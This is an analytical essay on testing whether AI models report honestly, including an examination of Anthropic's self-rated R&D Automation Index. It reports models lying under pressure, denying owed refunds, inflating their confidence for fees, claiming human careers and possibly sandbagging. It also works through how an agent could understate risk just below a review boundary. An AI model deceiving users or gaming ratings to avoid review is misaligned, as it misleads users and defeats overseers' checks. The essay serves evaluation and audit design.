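*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that separates lies from mistakes. Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.

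A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, without pressure. Another model converts every reply into a definite answer, and software compares the answers. The model being tested is lying if it contradicts its belief, and inaccurate if that belief is wrong. A model that consistently puts the poverty rate at 4%, and repeats this under pressure, is therefore inaccurate but honest. A model with no such belief can't count as lying.

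Among the models of that time, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was true, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 84% of the time. This supports the claim that the model had the right information when it made the false statement. But the automated verdicts agreed with hand labels in only 86% of a sample of 150, so small differences between models mean little.

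Some of the pressure prompts come close to asking for a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six categories, which include requests to generate misinformation and to continue drafts that already contain falsehoods. A model that complies may only be following instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another experiment with the MASK design, in which about 83% yielded to pressure. That figure probably also combines lies told out of obedience with lies told on the model's own initiative. By contrast, an agent choosing between "medium" and "high" has usually not been told to choose the wrong one.

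The same design works for bands. An evaluator first asks the model, in several fresh conversations, how risky a command is. The evaluator then repeats the question with the same facts but adds that a high rating means a two-day wait for review. In a third version, a low rating causes the wait. If the model's rating drops only when "high" causes the wait, the consequence probably explains the drop. If it drops in both versions, the longer prompt or the mention of a wait may be responsible.

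The neutral ratings have to agree with one another first, because a borderline command's rating may switch between medium and high by chance. The added text also mustn't imply that the command is safer than before. Ren and colleagues likewise avoided prompts that present new evidence, because it could change what the model believes.

### An incentive without an instruction to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) distinguishes deception on a model's own initiative from deception it is instructed to carry out. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, 18 models work as customer-service agents in fields such as airline refunds, health insurance and debt collection. In a typical case, the company's policy entitles a customer to a card refund, but the company would rather keep the money.

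Before the conversation, a neutral question tests whether the model can work out what the customer is owed. Only cases it gets right count towards the results. In one condition, the model then receives a private business goal that favours denying the refund, with no mention of lying. In another, it receives instructions to deny the refund and invent an explanation. The table shows how often six of the models made false claims to a simulated customer who began with little trust in them.

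| Model | False claims with an incentive only | False claims when told to deny |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had already identified what each customer was owed, so ignorance doesn't explain its false denials. The neutral question doesn't cover everything an agent might say, though. A model can correctly identify that a refund is due and still be wrong about a fee or a deadline. Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims far more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't necessarily more honest. Each percentage comes from at most 64 conversations, so DeepSeek's 53% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

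KnownLieBench's score counts only false claims, so an agent that never mentions the refund isn't counted as lying. An agent that must give a risk label can't stay silent in this way, unless the scale has a value like OpenHands' "unknown". A model that stays honest in KnownLieBench by saying little might therefore do worse when it has to choose a label.

Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers caught 72% of incentive-driven lies when they began with little trust and 32% when they began with a lot. The researchers had designed the customers to check less when they trusted more, so the result doesn't measure how people behave. It does illustrate a risk with self-ratings, since users who come to rely on them may stop checking them.

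Telling a model to be honest may not be enough. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had models sell products in a simulated market and tested six wordings of an instruction to be honest, including a polite request, a strict order and an ethical appeal. Under pressure to win sales, the models still fabricated product details in 43% to 93% of cases. Only a warning of a penalty to the seller's reputation made a substantial difference. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rates for the Gemma and Llama models stayed at 81% and 72%.

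### When a high rating brings in work

A rating can also determine whether an agent gets a task. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had gpt-oss-120b play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it fails. Easy tasks had an 85% chance of success and hard tasks 15%. They told the model whether its task was easy or hard, so it couldn't misreport out of ignorance. The model then reported either high or low confidence. Given the payoffs, the user should hand over a task only if its chance of success is above 60%.

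The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, so the success rate of tasks rated "high" depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of the tasks are easy, those rated "high" succeed 76% of the time, and the user should still hand them over to the model. If only 20% are easy, the success rate falls to 36%, and the user should do the tasks alone. With an honest agent, tasks rated "high" would succeed 85% of the time in both cases.

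In the prompt, the researchers told the model to maximise its fees, called it "strategic", and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, so these figures don't show that it would exaggerate without those instructions. More usefully, its reports changed when the payoffs did. The game had two rounds, and after a failure in the first, the user might not trust the agent in the second. When the researchers raised the weight of the first round's fee from 45% to 65%, the share of "high" reports on hard tasks rose by about 16 percentage points with users who were willing to trust the agent.

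Arghal and colleagues also prove that concern for reputation can't make such an agent fully honest in their two-round game. If the user assumes that every report is honest, they will attribute a failure after a "high" report to bad luck. The agent then loses no reputation by exaggerating, so it has a reason to start.

In another test, the model answered real maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. With a plain prompt, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. In the game, its overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a weaker guide to which answers were right, as the gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 29 percentage points to 14. Of the answers it rated at 90% or more, 87% were right with the plain prompt and 74% in the game. The game prompt was also longer and gave the model a role,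 so the payoffs may not explain the whole change. A stricter control would keep the game but pay the model the same whatever the user decides.

A user who knows that an agent exaggerates can discount its reports, but can't tell which of the tasks it rates "high" are the hard ones. Arghal and colleagues estimate that exaggeration eliminates 68% of the benefit an honest agent would have provided to a user who takes the reports at face value. Even if the user knows exactly how the agent reports, 71% of this loss remains.

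Some evidence suggests that models respond less to incentives than Arghal and colleagues' results imply. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* hardly reacted to higher penalties for wrong answers, and the paper concludes that they lack the strategic agency to act on their uncertainty. But those penalties applied to the answers, and the models had nothing to gain from giving any particular confidence rating. Arghal and colleagues also asked the model to work out the payoff from each possible report before choosing one, which may have made it more strategic.

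### Ratings just below a boundary

Two patches with nearly the same risk can be treated very differently if they fall in different bands. If high-risk patches wait two days for a reviewer and medium-risk patches are merged immediately, an agent that benefits from speed has no reason to understate the risk of a patch that is clearly medium. Its incentive is strongest for patches just above the boundary, where a small misstatement avoids the whole delay and is hard to dispute.

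A scoring rule that favours the truthful band gives little protection here. Under the rule described earlier, with a boundary at 70%, an agent that puts the chance of harm at 75% loses only 0.05 points on average by saying "medium" instead of "high", so it comes out ahead if avoiding review is worth more than that.

On a fine scale, this behaviour would produce bunching, with more ratings than expected just below the boundary and fewer just above it. Economists look for the same pattern in reported incomes near tax thresholds. For example, a model might rate 48 actions between 65 and 69 and 45 between 70 and 74 when nothing depends on the ratings. If a rating of 70 or more triggers a review, 32 ratings might move from the upper range to the lower one, changing the counts to 80 and 13.

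A cluster of ratings near a boundary is only weak evidence of gaming, since models prefer certain numbers anyway. It is essential to compare these ratings with ones that have no consequences. Moving the boundary is a further test, because the cluster should move with it if the model is gaming the ratings.

Three bands are too coarse to show ratings clustering at one point, but the number of ratings in each band can still reveal the behaviour. In this made-up example, a model rates the same 300 actions under three policies.

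| Labels that trigger a review | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| High | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| Medium and high | 205 | 35 | 60 |

When only "high" triggers a review, the model moves 35 actions from high to medium. When "medium" triggers one too, rating a high-risk action medium no longer avoids a review, so the model goes back to rating those actions high and moves 55 actions from medium to low. A model that was merely lenient would have given similar ratings under all three policies. Gaming can also be checked against ground truth, because the actions moved down to medium when only "high" triggers a review should cause harm more often than other medium actions.

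These patterns are predictions based on the incentives. Arghal and colleagues' experiment can't confirm them because its tasks had only two levels of risk, and neither was close to the user's threshold.

### Personas and separate conversations

Self-reports can change with the context even when no reward is involved. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open models about the source and limits of their expertise. With no assigned role, or in the role of an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their replies. When the prompt gave them the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician, they did so in only 36.2%, and some models in the neurosurgeon role described their years at medical school.

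Models playing a financial adviser acknowledged being AI in 35% of replies to the first question, compared with 4% for models playing a neurosurgeon. Across all the professional roles, the rate ranged from 3% for one model to 74% for another, and model size predicted the rate poorly.

Diep then tried to restore disclosure without removing the neurosurgeon role. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the disclosure rate only from 23% to 26%, while the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. As in the simulated market, a general appeal to honesty did much less than an instruction about the specific situation.

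Diep avoids calling the false biographies lies because the prompts explicitly gave the models human careers and Diep never directly asked whether they were AI. The study used only one wording for each role, but it shows that a model can readily report a fact about itself in one setting and omit it in another. A developer whose product presents the model as a senior security engineer should therefore test the model's risk ratings in that role, since results from the plain assistant may not carry over.

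*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave as their self-reports suggest. Eleven models completed questionnaires about how they would approach a specific task and then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. For each model, the researchers varied the randomness, the system prompt and the questionnaire over about 54 runs per task, and measured whether differences in the self-reports matched differences in behaviour.

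| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibration of confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (going along with others) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the model's behaviour was in line with its self-report only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation, which suggests that the self-report influenced the behaviour. A developer who asks an agent how cautious it will be, and then watches it work in the same conversation, may get reassuring results that are little guide to how it works elsewhere.

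The result for confidence is more encouraging for self-assessment, since most of the correlation remained in separate conversations, though not for every model. Across all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The correlations show only whether reports and behaviour vary together, so a model could overstate its caution by the same amount in every run and still have a perfect correlation.

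Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't make their behaviour match those reports. On the confidence task, the correlation between separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Consistency therefore doesn't prove that self-reports are true. General personality questionnaires did even worse, predicting almost nothing, which is a reason to ask a model about a specific action rather than whether it is careful in general.

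### Understating an ability

The incentives discussed so far favour ratings that let the work continue. A model that rates its own dangerous abilities may have the opposite incentive if a high rating would lead to restrictions. Deliberately understating an ability or performing below it is called sandbagging.

Sandbagging makes it harder to check a self-rating against a test. If a model rates its ability low and then fails the test, the rating and the test result agree, but the model may either lack the ability or be withholding it. Success is much stronger evidence, because a model that completes a difficult task must be able to do it, unless it found the answer some other way. Evaluators can investigate a low self-rating by comparing it with the model's results on related tasks and with the results of models of similar general ability. A gap wouldn't prove sandbagging, since models also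 underrate themselves by mistake.

*The Confidence Game* identifies another reason an agent might understate its ability. If the agent reports low confidence and the user does the task alone, nobody finds out whether the agent would have failed, so its reputation stays intact. According to Arghal and colleagues' theory, this can benefit the agent only when the user thinks most agents are dishonest. The model they tested almost never understated its ability, reporting low confidence on less than 2% of easy tasks.

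A model may also behave differently when its situation looks like a test. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because they can make a prompt look artificial and its output seem unable to mislead anyone. If a model is more honest in recognisable tests, those results will overstate its honesty in ordinary use. The zero rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are good results with simulated customers, but evaluators would need to compare them with records of real conversations before relying on them elsewhere.

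### A theory of when coarse reports stay truthful

Game theory helps explain when a biased rater's reports are still informative. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of "cheap talk", in which an informed sender can report anything without direct penalty and the receiver can't verify the report. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, the reports become less informative as the two sides' aims diverge, until the reports contain no information.

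In a simple version, an action's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent knows the risk and sends a report to a user, who then judges how risky the action is. The user's loss is the squared difference between this judgement and the real risk. The agent's loss is the squared difference between the judgement and a point 0.1 below the real risk, so the agent does best when the user slightly underestimates the risk, and both sides know this.

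Reports of exact numbers can't stay truthful. If the user believed them, an agent with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the user learned to add 0.1, the agent would have a reason to report 0.3.

An agent can still report truthfully with two bands if the boundary is at 0.7. The user then judges every "low" action to have a risk of 0.35 and every "high" action 0.85, the midpoints of the bands. If an action's risk is 0.65, the agent does best when the user judges it to be 0.55. That is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so the agent truthfully says "low". If the risk is 0.75, the best judgement for the agent is 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "high". The agent would gain from understating this risk slightly, but "low" would understate it too much.

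The boundary t has to be where the agent has no preference between the labels. Its ideal judgement there, t − 0.1, must lie halfway between the two midpoints, t/2 and (1 + t)/2:

t − 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4, so t = 0.7.

With the boundary at 0.5, the user would judge the risk to be either 0.25 or 0.75, and an agent with a risk between 0.5 and 0.6 would falsely say "low", which is the same behaviour that causes bunching. If the user noticed and took "low" to mean 0 to 0.6, the agent would start saying "low" up to 0.65, and the boundary would keep moving towards 0.7.

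A third band isn't possible with this bias. The condition at each boundary makes every band narrower than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three bands would have widths of w, w − 0.4 and w − 0.8. These add up to 1 only if w is about 0.73, which would make the top band's width negative. The same calculation gives the maximum number of bands for other biases.

| How much lower the agent wants the risk judged | Most bands that can stay truthful | Boundaries |
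|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

A single band tells the user nothing. With a bias of 0.1, the two bands still reduce the user's average squared error by 63% compared with having no report. But the bands aren't guaranteed to work, because if the user ignores every report, the agent has no reason to make its reports informative, and that situation is stable too.

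This theory applies to AI models only by analogy. It assumes that the agent has stable aims, knows the real risk and chooses its reports to serve those aims, and that nobody verifies the reports. Kocielnik and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a model's aims are stable across conversations, and earlier sections gave many examples of models that misjudge risk. The bias may also be large or variable. An agent that earns a fee for every task wants the highest rating however poor its chances, and in Arghal and colleagues' game its reports are informative mainly because the user might be dealing with an honest agent. Still, the theory shows that a coarse scale can produce more truthful ratings than a fine one, and that evenly spaced boundaries may not be the best choice when the rater is biased.

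### Vague labels, definitions and audits

Others would argue that coarse labels are easier to game, because an agent can defend almost any answer when the boundaries are vague. If an agent gives each of 100 actions a 5% chance of causing damage and 30 of them do, its estimates were too low. It is hard to show that any rating was false if the agent instead calls those actions "medium risk" and nobody has defined "medium".

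This objection is about vagueness rather than coarseness. A scale with three bands can have exact boundaries, and a scale from 0 to 100 is vague if nobody has decided what 70 means. In the cheap-talk model, vagueness does no harm, because the user learns what each label means from how the agent uses it and never needs to prove that a label was false. But anyone who wants to hold the agent to its ratings needs a definition of each label.

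Auditors can check ratings against anchored definitions. If the rules classify deleting a database without a backup as high risk, an agent that rates it "medium" is wrong, and two auditors should agree on that. Without the rule, they may end up arguing about what "medium" means. But a definition changes little if nobody checks the ratings, because the agent then faces no penalty for a false label.

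How many ratings to check depends on how much the agent gains from a false label and how reliably auditors recognise one. Suppose avoiding a review is worth 1 point to the agent, and auditors check a random 5% of medium ratings. If they recognise every understatement, the penalty has to exceed 20 points to make understating a net loss for the agent. If they miss half of the understatements because the wording is vague, the penalty has to exceed 40 points.

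Concentrating the checks on the band just below the boundary makes sense because understated ratings should collect there, but small audits can still miss them. If 40 of 1,000 medium ratings should have been high, a random sample of 50 will include two of them on average but has about a one in eight chance of including none.

A penalty affects a model only if it changes the model's training or if the model responds to being told about it. The market experiment suggests that some models respond and others don't, so a developer can't assume that announcing an audit will improve the ratings. The audit is still useful because it shows how often each label is wrong. A developer can also reduce the incentive to misreport by having a separate model, which isn't rewarded for finishing the task, assign the label.

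Audits should include some tasks that the agent turned down. If an agent labels a task "cannot" and a person does it instead, the label is never tested. Giving the agent a random sample of these tasks, in a setting where failure does no damage, would show how many it can do.

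## Anthropic's index of automated AI research, rated by Claude

Since September 2026, Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It shows Claude leading 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on Claude's own ratings, and a model's rating of its own share of the work is especially hard to check.

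Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at a level where AI at least collaborates, and that none of the measured areas was fully autonomous. Anthropic wants the public to see how close AI companies are to having a model build its own successor. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to Anthropic, other labs could produce the same measurement with outside validation.

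### Six levels of automation

The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Epoch listed more than sixty tasks that AI companies do, such as monitoring training runs, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
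| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
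| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites people to find better ways of making them.

Rating is difficult partly because the levels combine how much of the task the AI does with how closely a person directs it. Suppose Claude writes all the code for an experiment, but a researcher checks it every ten minutes and decides what comes next. Claude's share of the work suggests AL4, but the close direction suggests AL3.

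Work in which a person does most of the planning and Claude does most of the execution is probably common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Two careful raters could put such a session at different levels because they disagree about how much weight to give planning.

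### How Anthropic produces the ratings

Anthropic compiled a list of roughly 15,000 tasks from the work of a sample of its staff and grouped them into 542 sets of related tasks, which it calls nodes. A research agent then gathers evidence about how people and AI do the work in each node. The evidence comes from Slack, the company's messaging system, and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which describes the index as a prototype. A separate Claude judge reads the evidence and chooses a level.

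Because the two roles are separate, the judge doesn't pick its own evidence. But the records may be lopsided. A researcher who spends an afternoon deciding which experiment to run might leave one message about it, while an agent that runs the experiment leaves a long log. The judge could then underestimate the researcher's share.

Grouping the tasks into nodes also hides variation. If each task belongs to one node, a node contains about 28 tasks on average. Claude might lead 10 of them and collaborate on the other 18, and the whole node could still get AL3. The overall percentage then depends on how the nodes are weighted. A node that takes up 50 people's time could count the same as one that takes up one person's time, or 50 times as much.

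A list built from what staff do may also miss the most automated work. Once Claude handles a task entirely, staff no longer do it, so it may never enter the sample. This could partly explain the absence of AL5. Epoch anticipated that AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks human researchers do, such as writing a memo to summarise results. An index based on human tasks would then become less relevant as automation increases.

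The ratings for February must be retrospective, since Epoch didn't publish the scale until June. The same judge could therefore rate every month, but the early ratings depend on whatever records people kept at the time.

### What the agreement with staff shows

Anthropic had staff rate nodes without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic reports that Claude and staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members chose the same level only 35% of the time.

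Claude therefore seems to agree with staff better than staff agree with one another. The calculations that follow use Anthropic's figures but aren't Anthropic's own. They suggest that the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The 97% is the least informative of the three figures, because counting agreement within one level favours ratings near the middle. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so a rater who gave every node AL3 would be within one level of Claude's rating on all of that work, and on any AL2 work. Since 26% of the work was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3, and this rater would match Claude exactly on that share.

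To see what the 59% could mean, suppose two raters each choose the true level 59% of the time. Otherwise they are one level too high or one level too low, equally often, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 0.59² = 35% of the time, and both make the same mistake 2 × 0.205² = 8% of the time, so they should agree about 43% of the time.

Pairs of staff matched only 35% of the time. Under the same assumptions, this means a typical staff member is right 44% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match staff only 44% of the time. Claude matched them 59% of the time, which is too often for accuracy alone to explain, at least in this simple model.

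Anthropic may have combined several staff ratings before comparing them with Claude's. Individual mistakes partly cancel out, so the middle rating of a group is more accurate than a single rating. If each staff member had the same 44% accuracy, the middle rating of three would be right 62% of the time, and Claude would have to be right about 94% of the time to match it in 59% of cases. With five, the middle rating would be right 72% of the time, and Claude would have to be right about 77% of the time. If Anthropic did combine the ratings, 59% would be a good result, and comparing it with the 35% for individuals would be unfair.

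A shared default could also raise agreement. In the extreme case, a judge would rate every node AL3, while staff would ignore the node and choose AL3 59% of the time, AL2 and AL4 19% each, and other levels 3%. The judge would match staff exactly 59% of the time and be within one level 97% of the time, as Claude was, even though none of the ratings would contain any information about the nodes.

Claude rated roughly 64% of the nodes AL3, 26% AL4 and 10% AL2. It may have chosen AL3 whenever the evidence was unclear, and there is some sign that it used the levels less evenly than staff did. Two staff members picking levels at random in those proportions would have agreed 49% of the time. Staff actually agreed with each other only 35% of the time, so their ratings were probably more spread out than Claude's, at least if the nodes in the check resembled the rest.

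The shared default doesn't fully fit the figures either, because in the extreme case pairs of staff would match about 42% of the time rather than 35%. Perhaps the 35% comes from different nodes or different people than the 59%, or from a small number of ratings. A table of Claude's levels against each staff member's would settle most of this and show whether Claude and the staff agree about which nodes are AL4.

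### How easily the 26% could move

Agreement about AL4 matters most because the headline number includes only work on one side of the boundary between AL3 and AL4. A one-level error can move a node across that boundary, but it still counts as a success in the 97% figure.

Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across nodes, and a node counts as AL3 from 2.5 and as AL4 from 3.5. Claude's ratings for August then fit a curve with an average of about 3.17 and a standard deviation of about 0.52. On that curve, 26% of the work is at AL4 or above, 90% is at AL3 or above, and almost none is at AL5.

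The true share at AL4 would be 11% if Claude rated every node 0.3 of a level too high, and 47% if it rated every node 0.3 of a level too low. A bias of this size would hardly affect agreement within one level, so the published checks can't rule it out.

The rise since February, from under 1% to 26%, is harder to attribute to generous rating, because generosity couldn't account for it if Claude were equally generous in both months. With the same spread, a share of 1% corresponds to an average of about 2.29, so the average would have risen by almost 0.9 of a level, or more if the February share was well below 1%. That is a large change in six months, though it sounds less dramatic than a 26-fold increase.

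The comparison is valid only if the judge's standards and the quality of the records stayed the same. If staff wrote more about their agents in August than in February, the judge would have found more evidence of Claude's work even if nothing else had changed.

### Separating a grader's bias from the work

Anthropic acknowledges that the judge and the model it judges may share errors. For example, Claude might overlook a flaw in an experiment it ran, and the Claude judge might overlook the same flaw and conclude that the researcher who fixed it had contributed little. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company lists the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to evaluate AI's work among the obstacles to such measurements. Self-preference could also lead the judge to favor Claude's work.

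The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed a statistical model that can detect some of these biases. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues describe it in *Skewed Score* (2025). It treats each rating as the result of several influences that add together:

underlying score = quality of the item + leniency of the grader + extra leniency towards a particular source.

A set of cut-offs then converts the underlying score into one of the levels on the scale. The model estimates all of these quantities together, along with the uncertainty in each. It can do this only if different graders rate some of the same items and the items come from different sources.

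In this made-up example, Claude and staff rate how far AI led each project in a set. Half of the projects used Claude, and the rest used another company's model.

| Average rating | Claude's projects | Other model's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as grader | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Staff as graders | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Staff rate Claude's projects 0.2 higher than the other model's, perhaps because Claude did more of the work. Claude rates its own projects 0.5 higher than the other model's. The difference of 0.3 is Claude's extra leniency towards itself. Claude also rates the other model's projects 0.1 higher than staff do, which is general leniency. Without the second column, readers could see only that Claude rates its own projects 0.4 higher than staff do.

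The index probably has no such second column, because Claude presumably does most of the AI work at Anthropic. Anthropic could partly make up for this by asking another company's model to rate the same nodes, though it would have to share confidential records or run that model on its own computers. A different grader would be informative even if it were no more accurate than Claude.

Like any method that compares graders only with one another, the statistical model can't remove an error that they all make. If Claude and staff both forget the hours people spend planning, their inflated ratings will agree, and the model's estimates for the work will be inflated too.

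### Claude's success ratings in the Economic Index

Anthropic also uses Claude's judgement of its own work to study the economy. The January edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) is based on anonymised transcripts of people using Claude in November 2025. Its measures come from Claude's answers to questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether Claude succeeded.

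Anthropic uses the success ratings to estimate how much of a job Claude can do, weighting each task Claude covers by its importance and by Claude's success rate. Suppose a job consists of two equally important tasks, and Claude succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 50% of the time. Claude can then do 70% of the job. If Claude mistakes a third of its failures at the harder task for successes, the estimate rises to 78%.

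Such mistakes are easy to make from a transcript. A user may thank Claude for a spreadsheet formula and discover the next day that it gives the wrong totals. Other users get what they wanted and leave without comment.

Anthropic found that Claude's success rate is lower on tasks that would take a person longer, and notes that benchmarks show the same pattern. This is some evidence that the ratings put tasks in the right order, since a judge that called everything a success would not have produced this pattern. It doesn't show that the ratings are calibrated, which the job estimates also require.

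### Staff opinions as a yardstick

Using people's ratings instead of Claude's would not necessarily solve the problem. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Claude already scored near the top of most tests of autonomy, so the argument was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

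METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. Even if all 16 employees had given the same answer, a standard 95% interval would allow up to 19% of similar employees to disagree. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

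Some of that research compared people's impressions with measured results. In an experiment in the first half of 2025, AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). METR's original paper on the experiment reported that the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

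Becker and colleagues then had difficulty repeating the measurement with newer tools. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Timings were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. People's estimates of how much AI helps are therefore poor, and objective measurements are becoming harder to make.

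The staff who rated Anthropic's nodes had a somewhat easier question, because they had to say who did what on a particular kind of work but not estimate how long it would have taken otherwise. Their 35% agreement suggests that even this was difficult, so a perfect match with one employee would not show that Claude was right.

### Outside checks since October 2026

No outside group appears to have published its own ratings of the nodes by early November 2026. The closest check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up the company's progress. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

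METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

These results broadly fit the index. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and not yet by working autonomously, as one would expect if most work is at AL3 and none at AL5. But the assessment can't confirm the 26%, because progress could have roughly doubled whether Claude led 11% of the work or 47%. The assessment also depends partly on the views of Anthropic's staff, who provided the ratings for the company's own check.

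The staff surveys again gave much higher figures. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This doesn't strictly contradict a doubling of progress, because a researcher who works 12 times as fast might still have to wait for experiments to finish. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as calling the self-reports "challenging to interpret".

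The same article quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. The forecast is uncertain because the boundary of AL4 is uncertain, and it also depends on an assumption about how hard the next level is to reach. Epoch's definitions don't imply that the step from AL4 to AL5 is the same size as the step from AL3 to AL4.

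Outside reviewers can also disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a boundary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes checking harder but argues that publishing the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

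McCandlish also says that METR's assessment is separate from Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic intends to give those evaluators access to internal records and have them monitor measurements such as the index, so they could rate a random sample of nodes themselves. If nodes count equally and the evaluators put 26 out of 100 at AL4, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish 26% from 11% or 47%, if the evaluators' own ratings were sound.
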